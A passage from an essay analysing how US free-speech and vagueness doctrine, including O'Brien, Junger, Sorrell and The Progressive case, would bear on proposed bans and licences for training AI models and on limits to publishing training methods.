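Courts treat a law that regulates conduct much more leniently, even if it incidentally restricts expression. They uphold such a law if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. In the leading case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Courts have applied this approach to software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, but that courts should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

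A training run inside a data centre looks much more like conduct than speech, since nobody outside the company reads or hears anything. A flat ban on very deep looped models would therefore have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, if engineers remained free to write about loops. Licensing is suspect partly because it lets officials favour one speaker over another, and a flat ban gives them no such discretion. A licence to train should also be legally safer than a licence to release, because a company that is training a model is further from communicating anything to the public.

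Bans on training data may be harder to defend in court than rules about loops. A rule against training on virology data depends on the subject of the information, and the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. The government could answer that it was regulating how a dangerous tool is made, not the spread of facts, but a judge might still demand stronger evidence for a data ban.

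The most difficult case is the publication of a dangerous method. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A government that tried to stop researchers from publishing a training technique could win in court after the technique was already public.

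The Constitution also requires a criminal law to tell people clearly enough what it forbids. An engineer can count the layers in a design, but would struggle to know when a model matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". With up to 20 years in prison at stake, a court might refuse to enforce the Sanders-Casar definition unless Congress or the new agency made it much more precise.
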